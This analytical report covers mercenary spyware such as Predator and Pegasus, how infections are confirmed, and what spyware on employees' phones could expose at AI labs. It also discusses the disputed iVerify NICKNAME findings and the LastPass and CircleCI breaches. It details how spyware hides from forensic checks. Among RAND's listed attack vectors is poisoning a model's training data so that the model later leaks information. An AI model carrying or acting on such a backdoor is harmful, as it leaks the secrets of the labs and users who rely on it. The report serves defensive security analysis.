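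A lab should not count on this. The check reads a setting rather than the phone's location, so it would spare an American tourist in Paris but not an Indian engineer in San Francisco who had kept Indian settings. Intellexa can also change its own software. When the US imposed sanctions in 2024, it cited the spyware's use against Americans, so the check was either absent when they were targeted or not enough to protect them.

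### What leaves the phone, and who can see it

Besides messages, photos and stored passwords, Intellexa's brochure lists call recordings, browsing history, and the certificates and tokens that a phone uses to prove its owner's identity to other services. According to the 2020 document, Predator ranks the data and normally sends files last. It also takes account of the battery, the charger and the type of network, because heavy use of power or data might make the target suspicious.

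Even a short infection could expose a researcher's notes and conversations, though the data transferred might be far smaller than a frontier model. Amnesty found that Predator had uploaded about 50 megabytes from Cândido's phone by the morning after the link arrived. That is enough for around eight million words of plain text, but photos or recordings would fill the same space quickly, and nobody knows what the upload contained. A one-terabyte weights file is 20,000 times as large.

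The data passes through a chain of relay servers before it reaches a server in the customer's country. The chains in the leaked training video had three levels. Investigators who examine the phone's traffic can see only the first server, which helps explain why they can often identify the spyware but rarely the customer. In Cândido's case, the links matched a pattern that Amnesty uses to recognise Intellexa's servers. Related web addresses imitated Angolan news sites, but Amnesty could not say who had ordered the attack.

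The relays hide the customer from outsiders but not necessarily from Intellexa. In the training video, the instructor spends half an hour going through records from a customer's live system. The records include a failed attempt to infect the phone of a target in Kazakhstan, with the target's IP address and the phone's software version. Nothing in the video indicates that the customer had approved the connection.

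Another window briefly shows the login page for what Amnesty concludes is the customer's dashboard, with a username already filled in. Customers use this dashboard to add targets and read what the spyware has collected. The video is evidence that Intellexa had access, but it does not show anyone there reading a target's messages. Business records suggest that remote connections were routine. Intellexa bought seven licences for the remote-access software in June 2021, and Amnesty counted seven likely active customers about three months later.

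Amnesty accepts that a vendor needs some remote access to repair a complicated system, but thinks Intellexa's access went far beyond that. When Haaretz asked about it, a lawyer for Tal Dilian, the company's founder, replied that Dilian had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system", and did not answer the specific questions.

### Pegasus on a Serbian student's iPhone

Pegasus can infect a phone without any mistake by its owner. In August 2026, twelve people in Serbia, including a member of the country's student protest movement, contacted the SHARE Foundation after receiving Apple threat notifications. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports that an attacker had infected the student's iPhone with Pegasus through a zero-click attack on iMessage.

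Citizen Lab withheld the student's name on request. European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) reports that a student, Jelena Kontić, told a press conference that she was the first victim of Pegasus in 2026. She thought the motive might be her work on the movement's campaign in Serbian villages. Starks also describes the student's case as the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed, so the rector Vladan Đokić's case was not the first.

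Citizen Lab found traces of infection from a period spanning December 2025 and January 2026. It did not publish the exact dates and does not rule out further infections, so the traces do not show how long the phone was watched. The attackers may have had access for a few days rather than continuously for two months, or they may have returned at times that left no trace.

The traces that Citizen Lab found date from at least six months before Apple's warning. An AI lab that relied on such warnings might learn of an infection half a year after the spyware had taken a researcher's conversations from the phone. By then, a competitor could already have used a stolen training method.

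An update might have prevented the attack. Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, which came out in April 2025, about eight months before the infection. If that is right, the phone was running old software. But Citizen Lab does not give the phone's iOS version, so the case is not firm evidence that Pegasus customers have to rely on outdated phones.

SHARE Foundation's *Students and Opposition Politicians Targeted by Spyware* (2026) counts 14 targets: the phone with the confirmed Pegasus infection, 11 others that received Apple's warning, and two infected with a new version of NoviSpy, a different spyware. The foundation treats the 11 as "presumed infected", which is a sensible precaution, but their infections are not confirmed.

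Installing the NoviSpy variant requires physical access to the phone. Police had confiscated one of the two phones when they brought its owner in for questioning. The same could happen to a lab employee at a border or a police station abroad, and being careful with messages would not prevent it.

### What "persistent" means

Spyware is called persistent if it survives a restart, and much of it does not. In the leaked Intellexa offer, persistence was an optional extra that added €3 million to the €8 million base price. Google says many customers choose not to buy it and plan to reinfect the phone regularly instead. Persistence also makes spyware easier to detect.

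Cândido restarted his phone on the evening of 4 May 2024, which appears to have removed Predator less than a day after it was installed. The attackers then had to fool him again to reinfect the phone. Amnesty counted 11 further attempts over the following weeks, all of which seem to have failed, probably because he did not open the links.

Restarting the phone is less useful against a zero-click attack, because the operator can infect it again without tricking anyone. But each new infection counts toward the limit the customer has paid for. The Intellexa offer allowed 100 in total, so a customer who had to reinfect one phone every day would run out in just over three months. The base price works out to €80,000 per infection, which is a lot to spend on watching a local critic but very little compared with the $78 million that RAND gives as the training cost of GPT-4.

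An operator can therefore watch someone for a long time even if the spyware does not survive a restart. Google's report describes Carlos Martínez, a reporter at the Salvadoran news site El Faro, whose phone was infected for 269 days between June 2020 and November 2021. The total time is what matters to the target, whether it comes from one long infection or many short ones.

Some people remain targets for years. Ragıp Soylu, the Middle East Eye journalist who received three Apple notifications in 2026, believes state actors have repeatedly tried to hack his phone. The Lebanese journalist and filmmaker Radwan Mortada told Smalley that attackers used Pegasus against him in 2017 and 2021. He also received an Apple notification in the same round as Soylu's third.

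Warnings don't reliably show how many phones were infected or when they were attacked. Mortada received a warning days after the release of his documentary about the 2024 pager explosions in Lebanon. He says the timing in relation to his investigative work raises serious questions, but the attack may have come well before the release, since the warnings in Serbia arrived months late.

An AI researcher who replaced an infected phone would usually keep the same number, contacts and job, so whoever had wanted to watch them would still have the means and the reason to do so through the new one.

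### How investigators establish an infection

John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, told a Serbian news site that an ordinary user cannot reliably tell whether Pegasus has infected their phone. Investigators search a phone's logs and other leftover files for general signs of hacking and for signs they have linked to particular spyware.

In the Angolan case, the links in Cândido's WhatsApp messages established that someone had tried to infect his phone with Predator, but not that they had succeeded. The evidence that they had succeeded came from the phone's own records, which showed a program with the same name as a genuine part of the iPhone's software, running from a folder where the genuine one does not run. Amnesty had already seen Predator use that folder in other cases. The program also sent data on the day he appears to have opened the link.

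The Intellexa leak offered a rare chance to check investigators' findings against a vendor's own files. The 2020 document lists file names and settings that Predator used at the time, and they match samples that Citizen Lab had found while investigating attacks on people connected to Egypt. Amnesty had already identified two web addresses in the training video as Predator's. These matches are good reason to believe experienced investigators when they report an infection, though they don't show how many infections investigators miss.

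A phone's logs may show how much data a program sent, as they did in Angola, but not what the data contained. A lab would therefore have to assume that the operator had everything the phone could display or its microphone could pick up during the infection. The logs also don't usually identify the customer. Scott-Railton says the best evidence of who ordered an attack and where the data went is on the premises of the agency that used Pegasus, because NSO says the system keeps a log of each use there. An AI lab would have almost no chance of seeing those records, especially if the agency belonged to a foreign government.

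### Why a clean result does not prove a clean phone

Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021), based on an examination of many phones, rejected NSO's claim that Pegasus "leaves no traces whatsoever". But vendors do try hard to remove the traces. Intellexa's 2020 document describes a part of Predator that deletes the spyware in certain situations to keep investigators from finding it.

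The sample that Yuan and Avraham examined also interferes with crash reports that might expose it, and it hides the coloured dot that an iPhone displays when the microphone or camera is on. If it detects tools that researchers use, it stops, after reporting the reason to its operator and deleting files. It also deletes some of its files when the phone shuts down, so a restart can end an infection and destroy part of the evidence. Enough survived on Cândido's phone, however, for Amnesty to reach a firm conclusion.

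Delay also makes an investigation harder, because phones routinely discard old logs. Scott-Railton says that what an examination can establish depends partly on how soon after the attack it happens. If Apple's warning comes six months late, some of the evidence may already be gone. Investigators may also miss spyware that is new to them, because they rely partly on signs they have seen before.

A forensic examination that finds no spyware is more convincing when other evidence supports it. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) describes an investigative journalist who received a one-click Pegasus link in February 2025. An examination found no sign of Pegasus on her phone, and this result is convincing because she did not open the link. Costin Raiu's early finding of no compromise in the logs from Apple's latest round of notifications is weaker, because Apple does not describe the attacks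 behind its warnings and a zero-click infection could have removed its own traces.

When someone has received a warning, a clean examination still leaves a substantial risk that their phone had spyware, unless the examination catches nearly every infection. Suppose that half of the people who receive a warning had spyware on their phones, and that an examination detects 60% of infections and never raises a false alarm. These rates are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Out of 100 people with warnings, 50 had spyware, and the examination finds it on 30 of their phones. Of the 70 people who get a clean result, 20, or 29%, had spyware.

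Citizen Lab advises anyone who receives an Apple notification to presume the phone is infected and seek expert help immediately. It also recommends that family members and close collaborators have their phones checked. At an AI lab, those collaborators could include most of a research team.

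## Has spyware been used on people at AI companies?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that mercenary spyware infected the phone of anyone at a named AI lab. The closest case is from June 2025, when the phone security company iVerify said that hackers might have attacked six iPhones in the United States and the European Union. At least one apparently belonged to someone at an AI company. Apple says it has seen no credible sign of an attack.

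### The crashes that iVerify found

iVerify's software collects crash logs, the short records that an iPhone saves when a program fails. They are useful to investigators because many exploits work by corrupting a program's memory, which can make the program crash. For iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, the technical report on the case, researchers examined logs that nearly 50,000 phones had produced between April 2024 and January 2025.

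The suspicious crashes were all in imagent, the program that handles iMessage traffic, and involved changes to a contact's name and photo. iVerify traced them to a flaw it named NICKNAME and found that Apple had already fixed it in iOS 18.3. The flaw could have been part of a zero-click attack, but iVerify thinks a working attack would probably have needed other flaws too, which it did not find.

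iVerify says these crashes made up less than 0.001% of all the logs it collected. Its own table gives 0.0016%, or about one log in 62,500, while its public announcement gives 0.0001%. The crash was rare on any of these figures, but imagent hardly ever crashes at all. Its crashes of every kind made up 0.0042% of the logs, so the suspicious kind accounted for more than a third of them. Rarity alone therefore says little, since a rare crash could come from a rare attack or from an ordinary bug that seldom causes trouble.

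iVerify's case depends more on whose phones crashed. It found the crashes only on phones linked to organisations that reported credible earlier attacks on their members. One of the owners had also noticed people physically following or watching them.

Two of the phones provided further evidence. One belonged to a senior European Union government official, who received an Apple threat notification about thirty days after the crash. On the other, several message attachment folders began changing 20 seconds after the crash, and iVerify later found them empty. Attackers have removed traces in a similar way in confirmed spyware cases, but iVerify accepts that the owner might have deleted many messages at once.

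The second phone went through a similar round of changes about 80 days later. iVerify says these changes followed another crash, but in its published timeline they began the day before the phone recorded sending a crash report to Apple. The later round is therefore weaker evidence of a clean-up than the first.

iVerify had "moderate confidence" that someone had tried to exploit these phones, and the same confidence that at least one attempt had succeeded. It acknowledged that it had no "smoking gun". It had high confidence only in the narrower claim that an attacker could feasibly use the flaw, and its tests left a gap even there. The researchers managed to send a profile update only between people who had already been in contact, and they did not establish how a stranger would get around that.

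### Was one of the owners from an AI company?

The technical report mentions technology companies and "tech executives" but not AI. In its announcement, iVerify (2025) lists "A.I. companies" alongside political campaigns, media organisations and governments. News coverage also varied. Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* mentions one AI company and NewsNation's *Spyware suspected on iPhones of US, EU political figures* mentions several, while Fortune (2025) describes the people only as working in government, politics, tech and journalism.

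These descriptions are compatible, since an executive at an AI company is also a tech executive. But all the information came from iVerify, which did not name the phones' owners or their employers, so repetition in the press does not confirm it. The six phones were also split among four groups, so at most a few belonged to people from AI companies, and perhaps only one did.

Even if iVerify's description is right, the "AI company" could be a small business that builds products on another company's model rather than a frontier lab. It is also unclear what iVerify found on the AI employee's phone. The Apple notification went to the European official, and iVerify does not say who owned the phone with the emptied folders, so the AI employee's phone may have shown only an unusual crash.

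iVerify also suggested, cautiously, that China might be responsible. According to its announcement, every victim had been a target of the Chinese Communist Party before, or was doing business that the party opposed or took an interest in, or had campaigned against it. The business category could easily include someone at an AI company whom nobody had hacked before. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder and chief operating officer, made a stronger claim to Axios, saying that Chinese state-linked groups had previously hacked or watched the known potential targets. Either way, a history of Chinese hacking against these people is weak evidence about who caused these particular crashes.

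If China was behind the suspected NICKNAME attacks, they may not have involved mercenary spyware. iVerify did not identify a spyware vendor, and Chinese state groups have many zero-days of their own. A confirmed attack would be good evidence that someone had hacked an AI company employee's phone, but the lab would still not know whether the attacker had bought the tool or built it.

### How many phones were affected?

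In its announcement, iVerify counted six phones that it believed the same attacker had targeted. It said four had clear signatures of NICKNAME and two had clear signs of successful exploitation. Axios also reports six possible targets, but says only three of the phones had unusual crashes. MacTech (2025), summarising an NBC News report, says all six showed evidence of exploitation. The technical report does not give a total.

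iVerify appears to have suspected an attack on six phones, seen the unusual crash on three or four, and thought the attacker had got into one or two. MacTech's account claims more than iVerify's own.

iVerify's numbers are still hard to fit together. Both the official's phone and the phone with the emptied folders had the crash. If those are the two with signs of successful exploitation, they should also be among the four with signatures of NICKNAME, which leaves two of the six phones unexplained. One possibility is that iVerify found them later, because its announcement describes activity as recent as March 2025, two months after the period covered by the technical report.

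The announcement also makes a stronger claim than the technical report. It refers to "clear signs" of success on two phones, while the technical report states moderate confidence that at least one was compromised. The technical report's wording is safer to rely on because it appears alongside the evidence.

### Apple's reply

Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering and architecture, rejected the claim of a targeted attack on Apple's users in a response quoted in SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*. He said Apple had thoroughly analysed iVerify's information and strongly disagreed with the claim. He said data from iPhones in use pointed to a "conventional software bug", which Apple had identified and fixed in iOS 18.3. He also said iVerify had not supported its claims with "meaningful technical evidence", and that Apple knew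 of no credible indication that the bug was connected to an attempted or active attack.

Apple and iVerify agree that the bug was real and that Apple fixed it, but they disagree about whether anyone used it. Apple's notification to the European official does not settle this, because Apple may have detected an attack that had nothing to do with NICKNAME. Apple says that outside organisations have no information about what caused a notification, so iVerify could only infer a connection from the timing. The thirty-day gap is weak evidence of one, especially as the alerts in Serbia came at least six months after the infection.

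Each company benefits if its version is believed. iVerify sells phone security, and evidence of hidden attacks on iPhones helps it find customers. In *iVerify Named the Only Mobile Security Company in OpenAI's Trusted Access*, Cole also promotes iVerify's place in an OpenAI security programme and argues that organisations can no longer rely on patching alone. That was in 2026, after the NICKNAME findings, so it cannot have influenced them. Apple depends on the iPhone's reputation for security, which an undetected campaign against American political staff would damage. But Apple has acknowledged other attacks on its phones, by suing NSO and sending threat notifications.

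iVerify at least published its reasoning in detail. It also said that independent experts had vetted the findings, among them Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who specialises in Apple software. The conclusion it attributes to them, however, is that phone compromise is real and is happening in the United States. An expert could agree with that and still doubt that anyone had attacked these six phones.

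Apple is much better placed to resolve the disagreement, but it published only its conclusion. If an ordinary bug caused the crash on four of iVerify's 50,000 phones, and those phones are typical, the same crash should have occurred on about 8,000 of every 100 million iPhones. Most of those would belong to people no government has reason to watch. Krstić referred to data from iPhones in use, so Apple may have found this pattern, but nobody else can check without the figures.

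### Could the pattern be a coincidence?

iVerify's main argument is that the crashes occurred only on the phones of people who were likely targets. How convincing this is depends on how many such people were in the sample to begin with.

Suppose that the crash is an ordinary bug, equally likely to occur on any phone, and that a crash on one phone does not affect the chance of a crash on another. If half of the monitored phones belong to high-risk people, the probability that all six crashes occur on their phones is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If nine in ten phones belong to high-risk people, the probability is about 53%, and the pattern would not be surprising.

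Six is a generous number to use, because it includes phones on which iVerify may not have seen the crash. With three or four phones, coincidence becomes easier to believe:

| Share of phones owned by high-risk people | Three phones | Four phones | Six phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 53% |

iVerify does not give the true share. It writes that the "overwhelming majority" of its users are rank-and-file people, including consumers and employees of banks, technology companies, non-profits and government agencies. If that means that only about a tenth were high-risk, coincidence is very unlikely under these assumptions, even with three phones.

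But rank-and-file employees can also be high-risk by iVerify's standard. iVerify says the crashes occurred on phones associated with organisations that face a heightened risk, which could include the phone of a junior employee at a government agency or a campaign. Phones linked to such organisations may be much more common than phones that belong to prominent people.

A later comment from iVerify also raises doubts about how ordinary its users were. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that many of the people who had their phones checked two years earlier, in late 2024, were "elites" with reasons to suspect spyware. That date falls within the period the NICKNAME study covers. However, the comment is about iVerify's checks for consumers, and the study may have drawn on a different mix of phones.

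The assumption that every phone is equally likely to crash is also doubtful. Journalists and campaign staff tend to have many contacts and exchange many messages, so their phones may process more profile updates than most. If so, an ordinary bug would show up on their phones more often even without an attacker. Comparing their phones with equally busy phones of people at low risk would help rule this out.

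The calculation is also valid only if iVerify decided who was high-risk before it looked at whose phones had crashed. Otherwise it could easily have found a reason to call those people high-risk, because almost anyone who works in government, politics, the media or technology could plausibly interest a foreign state.

iVerify argues that a sample of about 1,000 phones should be enough to reveal repeated patterns across different models, regions and kinds of user, and that it had nearly 50 times as many. That is reasonable for common behaviour. A crash that affects one phone in 12,500, however, would probably not appear among 1,000 phones at all. Even 50,000 phones produced only a handful of cases, and a single crash on the phone of an ordinary retiree would have broken the pattern.

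The crashes were worth investigating, and the emptied folders are harder to dismiss than the statistics. But Cole's own description to Axios, a "body of circumstantial evidence", is about right, so it would be a mistake to cite NICKNAME as a known spyware attack on an AI company.

### The exploit developer whom Apple warned

The closest parallel outside AI involves Trenchant, the L3Harris division whose general manager, Peter Williams, sold exploits to a Russian broker. In 2025 Apple warned a former Trenchant developer that someone had targeted his personal iPhone with mercenary spyware. Franceschi-Bicchierai reported in TechCrunch that Trenchant had suspected the man of leaking its tools and had fired him weeks before the warning. The developer says the accusation was wrong and believes it led to the attack.

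His denial became easier to believe in October 2025, when Williams pleaded guilty. But neither the plea nor Apple's warning identifies who targeted the developer.

Franceschi-Bicchierai calls this possibly one of the first documented cases of spyware aimed at someone who makes zero-days. Unlike most publicly known targets, this man was probably targeted because of his technical job, and an AI researcher might be targeted for the same reason. He had worked on a small set of secret files worth millions of dollars, and he knew how they worked.

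The motive may still have been something other than theft, since someone trying to find out how Trenchant's tools had leaked would have wanted a suspected leaker's messages. A rival who wanted the tools would also have been interested in his phone, but would have had more to gain while he still worked at Trenchant. We can't tell which explanation is right from the date of Apple's warning, because the attack may have taken place well before Apple sent it.

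A government might target a researcher at an AI lab to obtain a training method, or to find out whether the researcher had passed information to someone else. The lab is in a worse position if it has dismissed the researcher, because its security team would have no authority over a former employee's personal phone. The former employee would still remember the research and might still be discussing it with old colleagues.

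### Why the lack of confirmed cases proves little

The NICKNAME report does not seem to have led to a confirmed case at a named AI lab in the year and a half since. Spying on AI companies has received plenty of attention in that time, but *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) puts other kinds of incidents first, such as a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

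Most people who receive a spyware warning never say so in public. In August 2026 Apple sent warnings to users in 110 countries, and Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026) quotes John Scott-Railton as saying that behind each warning made public was "a huge notification iceberg". When Apple warned people in 99 countries that autumn, Smalley could identify only two recipients who had announced it themselves by early November. One of them, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, called his warning a "badge of honour", but an engineer at an AI lab is less likely to see it that way.

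The lab may not know either. Apple sends its notifications directly to the user, on the iPhone and by email, so an employee who received one on a personal phone could keep it private. This also makes it harder for a lab to hide every case, because it cannot stop Apple from warning its staff, any of whom could post a screenshot. The lack of public reports is therefore some evidence that spyware customers have not targeted hundreds of lab employees, but much weaker evidence that they have not targeted two or three.

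Many infected people receive no warning. Smalley reports that, according to iVerify, Apple did not notify the owners of the phones on which iVerify found the Coruna or DarkSword exploit kits. About three-quarters of the detections in iVerify's 2026 study involved criminals using one of these kits, and the rest involved mercenary spyware such as Pegasus.

Based on these figures, somebody at a large AI company has probably carried an infected phone. iVerify detected 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of company phones, so scanning 5,000 phones once would find three or four. Roughly one of those would be mercenary spyware if the same proportions held. An AI lab may differ from the average company, though. It should do better against old exploits if it enforces updates, but might do worse against Pegasus if it interests foreign governments. The rates also come from a company that sells detection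 software.

On these numbers, an infection at a lab would more likely come from a criminal seeking passwords or cryptocurrency than from a government seeking AI research. With Coruna alone, criminals have stolen cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 Apple devices. Cole called this kind of attack "just cybercrime", not aimed at stealing intellectual property.

A spyware notification from Apple would not prove that an AI company employee was targeted because of their work. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) describes warnings that reached a limousine driver in Australia and, in Ottawa, the children of a bus driver and a stay-at-home mother. Some may have had connections that iVerify did not know about, but it found no obvious reason for anyone to spy on them.

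The lack of public cases should change anyone's estimate only a little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a government has used mercenary spyware on a frontier lab's staff, and suppose such an attack would have had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now. There would then be an 80% chance of seeing no public cases if an attack had happened, and a 100% chance if it had not, so seeing none should lower the estimate from 50% to about 44%. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and a higher one would lower the estimate further. The lack of cases doesn't make a hidden attack more likely under any assumption, because there would also be no cases if nobody had attacked.

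## What could spyware on an employee's phone expose?

Nobody has shown publicly what an attacker took from the phone of someone at an AI lab, so any estimate has to start from what such a phone stores, picks up and can open. The spyware rarely limits what an attacker can collect. *New iOS Exploit "DarkSword" and a New Era of Mobile Security* (Shaheen, Shively and colleagues, 2026), a client briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight that summarises Google's research, reports that attackers using the DarkSword iPhone kit can collect much the same range of material as Predator's customers. The main limits are the lab's rules on what staff may open on a phone and where they may carry one.

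### Conversations near the phone

Spyware that controls a phone's microphone can record everyone in the room, including people the attacker hasn't targeted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list phones, laptops, headsets and wearables among the devices that an attacker could use to watch or listen to sensitive work without stealing files. They worry about meetings such as research reviews, debugging sessions and discussions of a model's architecture.

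Spyware on an employee's phone could record conversations inside an AI lab without anyone having to plant a device there, because employees already bring their phones to work. Earlier eavesdropping operations had to get a device into the building. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers to plant microphones in East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil worth billions of dollars.

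Spyware can record through a phone's microphone, but a phone in a bag picks up only muffled speech. The attacker also has to search hours of audio for the useful parts, though transcription software has made that much less work. RAND recommends keeping personal and unapproved devices out of the most sensitive research areas, but would allow company-managed ones. A company phone can carry Pegasus too, so a lab worried about spyware would have to keep out every phone. Even then, the rule would not cover work calls that employees take at home.

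### Work chat and email

At a lab that lets people read work messages on their phones, the chat history may be worth more to a thief than anything the microphone picks up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company where Dr. Chen, who works on training data, asks a colleague how a new training recipe depends on the data it uses. The colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read. Anyone who breaks into one of their accounts now has a method that, in this invented example, saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. People in any office share more than they need to, as this colleague does, because it is quicker.

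In this example, the risk of exposure grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader's phone independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being infected while the message is available. The chance that at least one infected phone can display the recipe is about 4.9% with 50 readers and about 0.5% with five. In RAND's safer version, the recipe's owners send Dr. Chen a summary that answers her question, without sharing the recipe.

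Companies can also control how phones receive messages. In 2022, LastPass, which makes a password manager, required employees to enrol their phones in management software before they could get company email. The company could then erase its data from a phone remotely, according to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. Remote erasure helps when a phone is lost, but it does little about messages that spyware has already copied.

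RAND suggests replacing the phone's own mail app with an approved one, or banning mobile email altogether. An approved app may stop weaker malware, but not spyware that controls the whole phone. Only the ban protects email from that kind of spyware, but it inconveniences people who work across time zones.

### Login approvals and saved passwords

Many employees type a password on a laptop and confirm the login on a phone. LastPass used phones this way in 2022, through Microsoft's Authenticator app. A thief who has the password still needs the phone to log in. This gives less protection if an attacker controls the phone, and even less if the phone also stores the password. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in guidance quoted by the ICO, warns that a compromised personal device could give an attacker "relatively easy access" to data in the browser and to saved credentials.

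What an attacker can do with a stolen password depends on what else the company requires for access. LastPass employees working remotely could reach the internal network only from a company laptop, so a password and an approval on a phone would not have been enough. RAND's measures include administrator rights that expire after a set time and a rule that nobody can open the most sensitive material alone. These measures should greatly limit what an attacker can reach with one person's credentials, however they were stolen.

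### Location and contacts

A phone's contacts, calendar and location history can reveal who works with whom, which is sensitive information at an AI lab. In the strictest version of RAND's imaginary company, Dr. Chen cannot contact anyone on the training team because she does not know who is on it. The group chats and meeting invitations on one team member's phone could reveal the whole team's membership.

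Location data also shows when someone travels, and attackers can get physical access to devices at borders and hotels more easily than at an office. RAND notes that countries often inspect devices at airports under the guise of security checks, and that capable attackers can get at devices left in hotel rooms. A lab can require approval for trips to high-risk countries. Spyware can also expose an employee's contact list, which probably includes people at several competing labs because the field is small, and a lab can't stop its employees from having friends in the industry.

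None of this information is a trade secret in itself. Its main use is to help an attacker decide whom to approach and when.

### Private matters that someone could use for pressure

Most people's phones contain something they would not want a stranger to have, such as medical results, debts or messages to a lover. The phone of a researcher from abroad might reveal a visa problem or the address of parents who live under the government doing the spying.

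Reading an employee's messages shows what the person needs, fears or hides, which would help someone blackmail or seduce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that blackmailers often create their own leverage by persuading someone to do a small improper favour, then telling them it was a serious offence and threatening to report it. Foreign intelligence services have also used long romantic relationships to get information, and the conferences and meetups of the small frontier AI research community give them places to start such relationships.

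There is no confirmed case of anyone blackmailing an AI researcher with material from spyware. But blackmail deserves more attention than most security plans give it, because a frightened employee can reveal information that isn't on their phone, including work that never appeared on any screen outside the office.

RAND recommends requiring people with the most sensitive access to tell the company about relationships that could expose them to coercion. But an employee who expects to lose a job or a visa over the disclosure will probably say nothing. The lab also has to protect the records it collects, since they contain the information a blackmailer wants. RAND separately recommends that staff be able to report security concerns without fear of reprisal. That may help more, because a threat to expose someone is weaker if they can safely go to the company first.

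### Where algorithmic insights reside

Insights are harder to keep off phones than any other research asset because they exist in so many copies. Besides the main code, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list copies in researchers' local notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, shared documents (such as Google Docs and Notion), abandoned code branches, and drafts of papers and conference talks. Several of these open as easily on a phone as on a laptop. Companies rarely monitor the extra copies as closely as the originals.

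An insight is also more exposed when more people need to know it. A research team of six might keep an idea to itself for a while, but the engineers who run the training and the staff who maintain the computers may need to know it before the lab can use it. Competitors can also work out some insights from the finished product, without stealing anything. RAND gives reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders noticed and reproduced.

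The notes from RAND's workshop add an easily overlooked type of insight, knowledge of what does not work. A message complaining that a popular method failed at large scale could be very valuable to a competitor about to spend months on the same method.

According to RAND's published summary of the study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or an observed screen. This is why people matter so much in their analysis. They identified 44 ways of obtaining insights without permission, which they call attack vectors, and carried 38 of them over from RAND's earlier work on weights. Of the six they added, five concern what people know, say or display:

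- former employees who take knowledge with them
- friendly conversations designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder

The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks information.

Only seven of the 44 vectors belong to the category of human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, seduction and similar approaches. But the 20 specialists RAND consulted, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, consistently made it their top concern. Only three of them are listed as experts in human intelligence, so the ranking doesn't simply reflect specialists promoting their own field. It is still based on judgement rather than a count of real thefts, and only one of the 20 is listed as an expert in AI research.

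RAND did not rate phone spyware separately. Its study puts phones in the category of surveillance through other devices, and the flaws that spyware exploits in the category of running unauthorised code. The study is therefore good evidence that conversations and screens can expose insights, but it does not show how often this would happen through a phone.

### Why the weights are different

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which would fill or exceed the storage of almost any phone. Storing each parameter in half a byte would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes and somewhat reduce the model's quality, but an employee would still have no reason to keep it on a phone.

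The table gives rough sizes to show the difference in size between model weights and insights. It assumes 40 bytes per line of code, a recording at 16 kilobits per second, and speech at 150 words a minute with six bytes per word.

| Item | Approximate size | How many would equal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | 1 |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 1 million |
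| Recording of a 30-minute call | 3.6 megabytes | 560,000 |
| Transcript of the same call | 27 kilobytes | 74 million |

RAND treats large insights as harder to steal than small ones, which makes sense for a spy who has to remember them. With spyware, size makes almost no difference, because fifty thousand lines of code would leave a phone about as quickly as a few photos. The risk to the code therefore depends on whether it is ever on the phone. If a lab keeps its code off phones, spyware would mostly expose what people say and write about it.

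RAND's earlier report on weights calls for labs to store them only on servers, never on local devices such as laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this removes whole categories of attack, but they doubt that a lab could isolate its insights as completely, since people need them to do their jobs. RAND's rule is a recommendation, and some labs may not follow it. The credentials that control access to a server are also small, so file size does not protect them. The safety of the weights therefore depends on the controls around the servers, which could be weak even if no employee's phone holds any weights.

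### LastPass and CircleCI

The nearest precedents involve computers rather than phones. In August 2022 attackers compromised a LastPass developer's work laptop and a senior engineer's home computer. They combined what they got from the two machines to copy a backup of the company's customer database. The UK Information Commissioner's Office refers to a single "threat actor" for convenience but did not confirm that the same person or group was behind both break-ins.

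The attackers obtained the email addresses of 1.63 million British customers and the encrypted password vaults of 1.2 million. The ICO has seen no evidence that the attackers read the passwords inside, but TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* reports that researchers have since linked a string of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. Both could be true, because LastPass warned that attackers might guess customers' weaker master passwords and open the stolen copies, with no time limit on their attempts.

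LastPass had kept a crucial decryption key in the password vaults of only four senior employees, so after the first break-in it believed the key was safe. But it also let those employees open their work vaults on personal devices and link them to their private vaults, so that one master password opened both. The ICO (2025) based its fine on these two practices. An AI lab that limits a secret to a few people makes them much more valuable as targets, so it has to protect them at home as well as at work.

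The copying ended on 22 September, but LastPass's security team did not learn of the first warnings from the second break-in until 2 November, partly because two groups of staff were unsure who should deal with them. LastPass banned its employees from linking their accounts in 2023 and finished giving all of them company-owned mobile devices at the end of 2024.

On 16 December 2022, attackers compromised the work laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, whose service builds and tests other companies' software. The company's antivirus software did not detect the malware. Compromising that one laptop let the attackers take customers' keys and tokens for other systems six days later. CircleCI began investigating only after a customer reported suspicious activity on 29 December. It had to tell all its customers to replace the secrets they had stored with it. When it published its account, fewer than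 five customers had reported resulting break-ins to their other systems.

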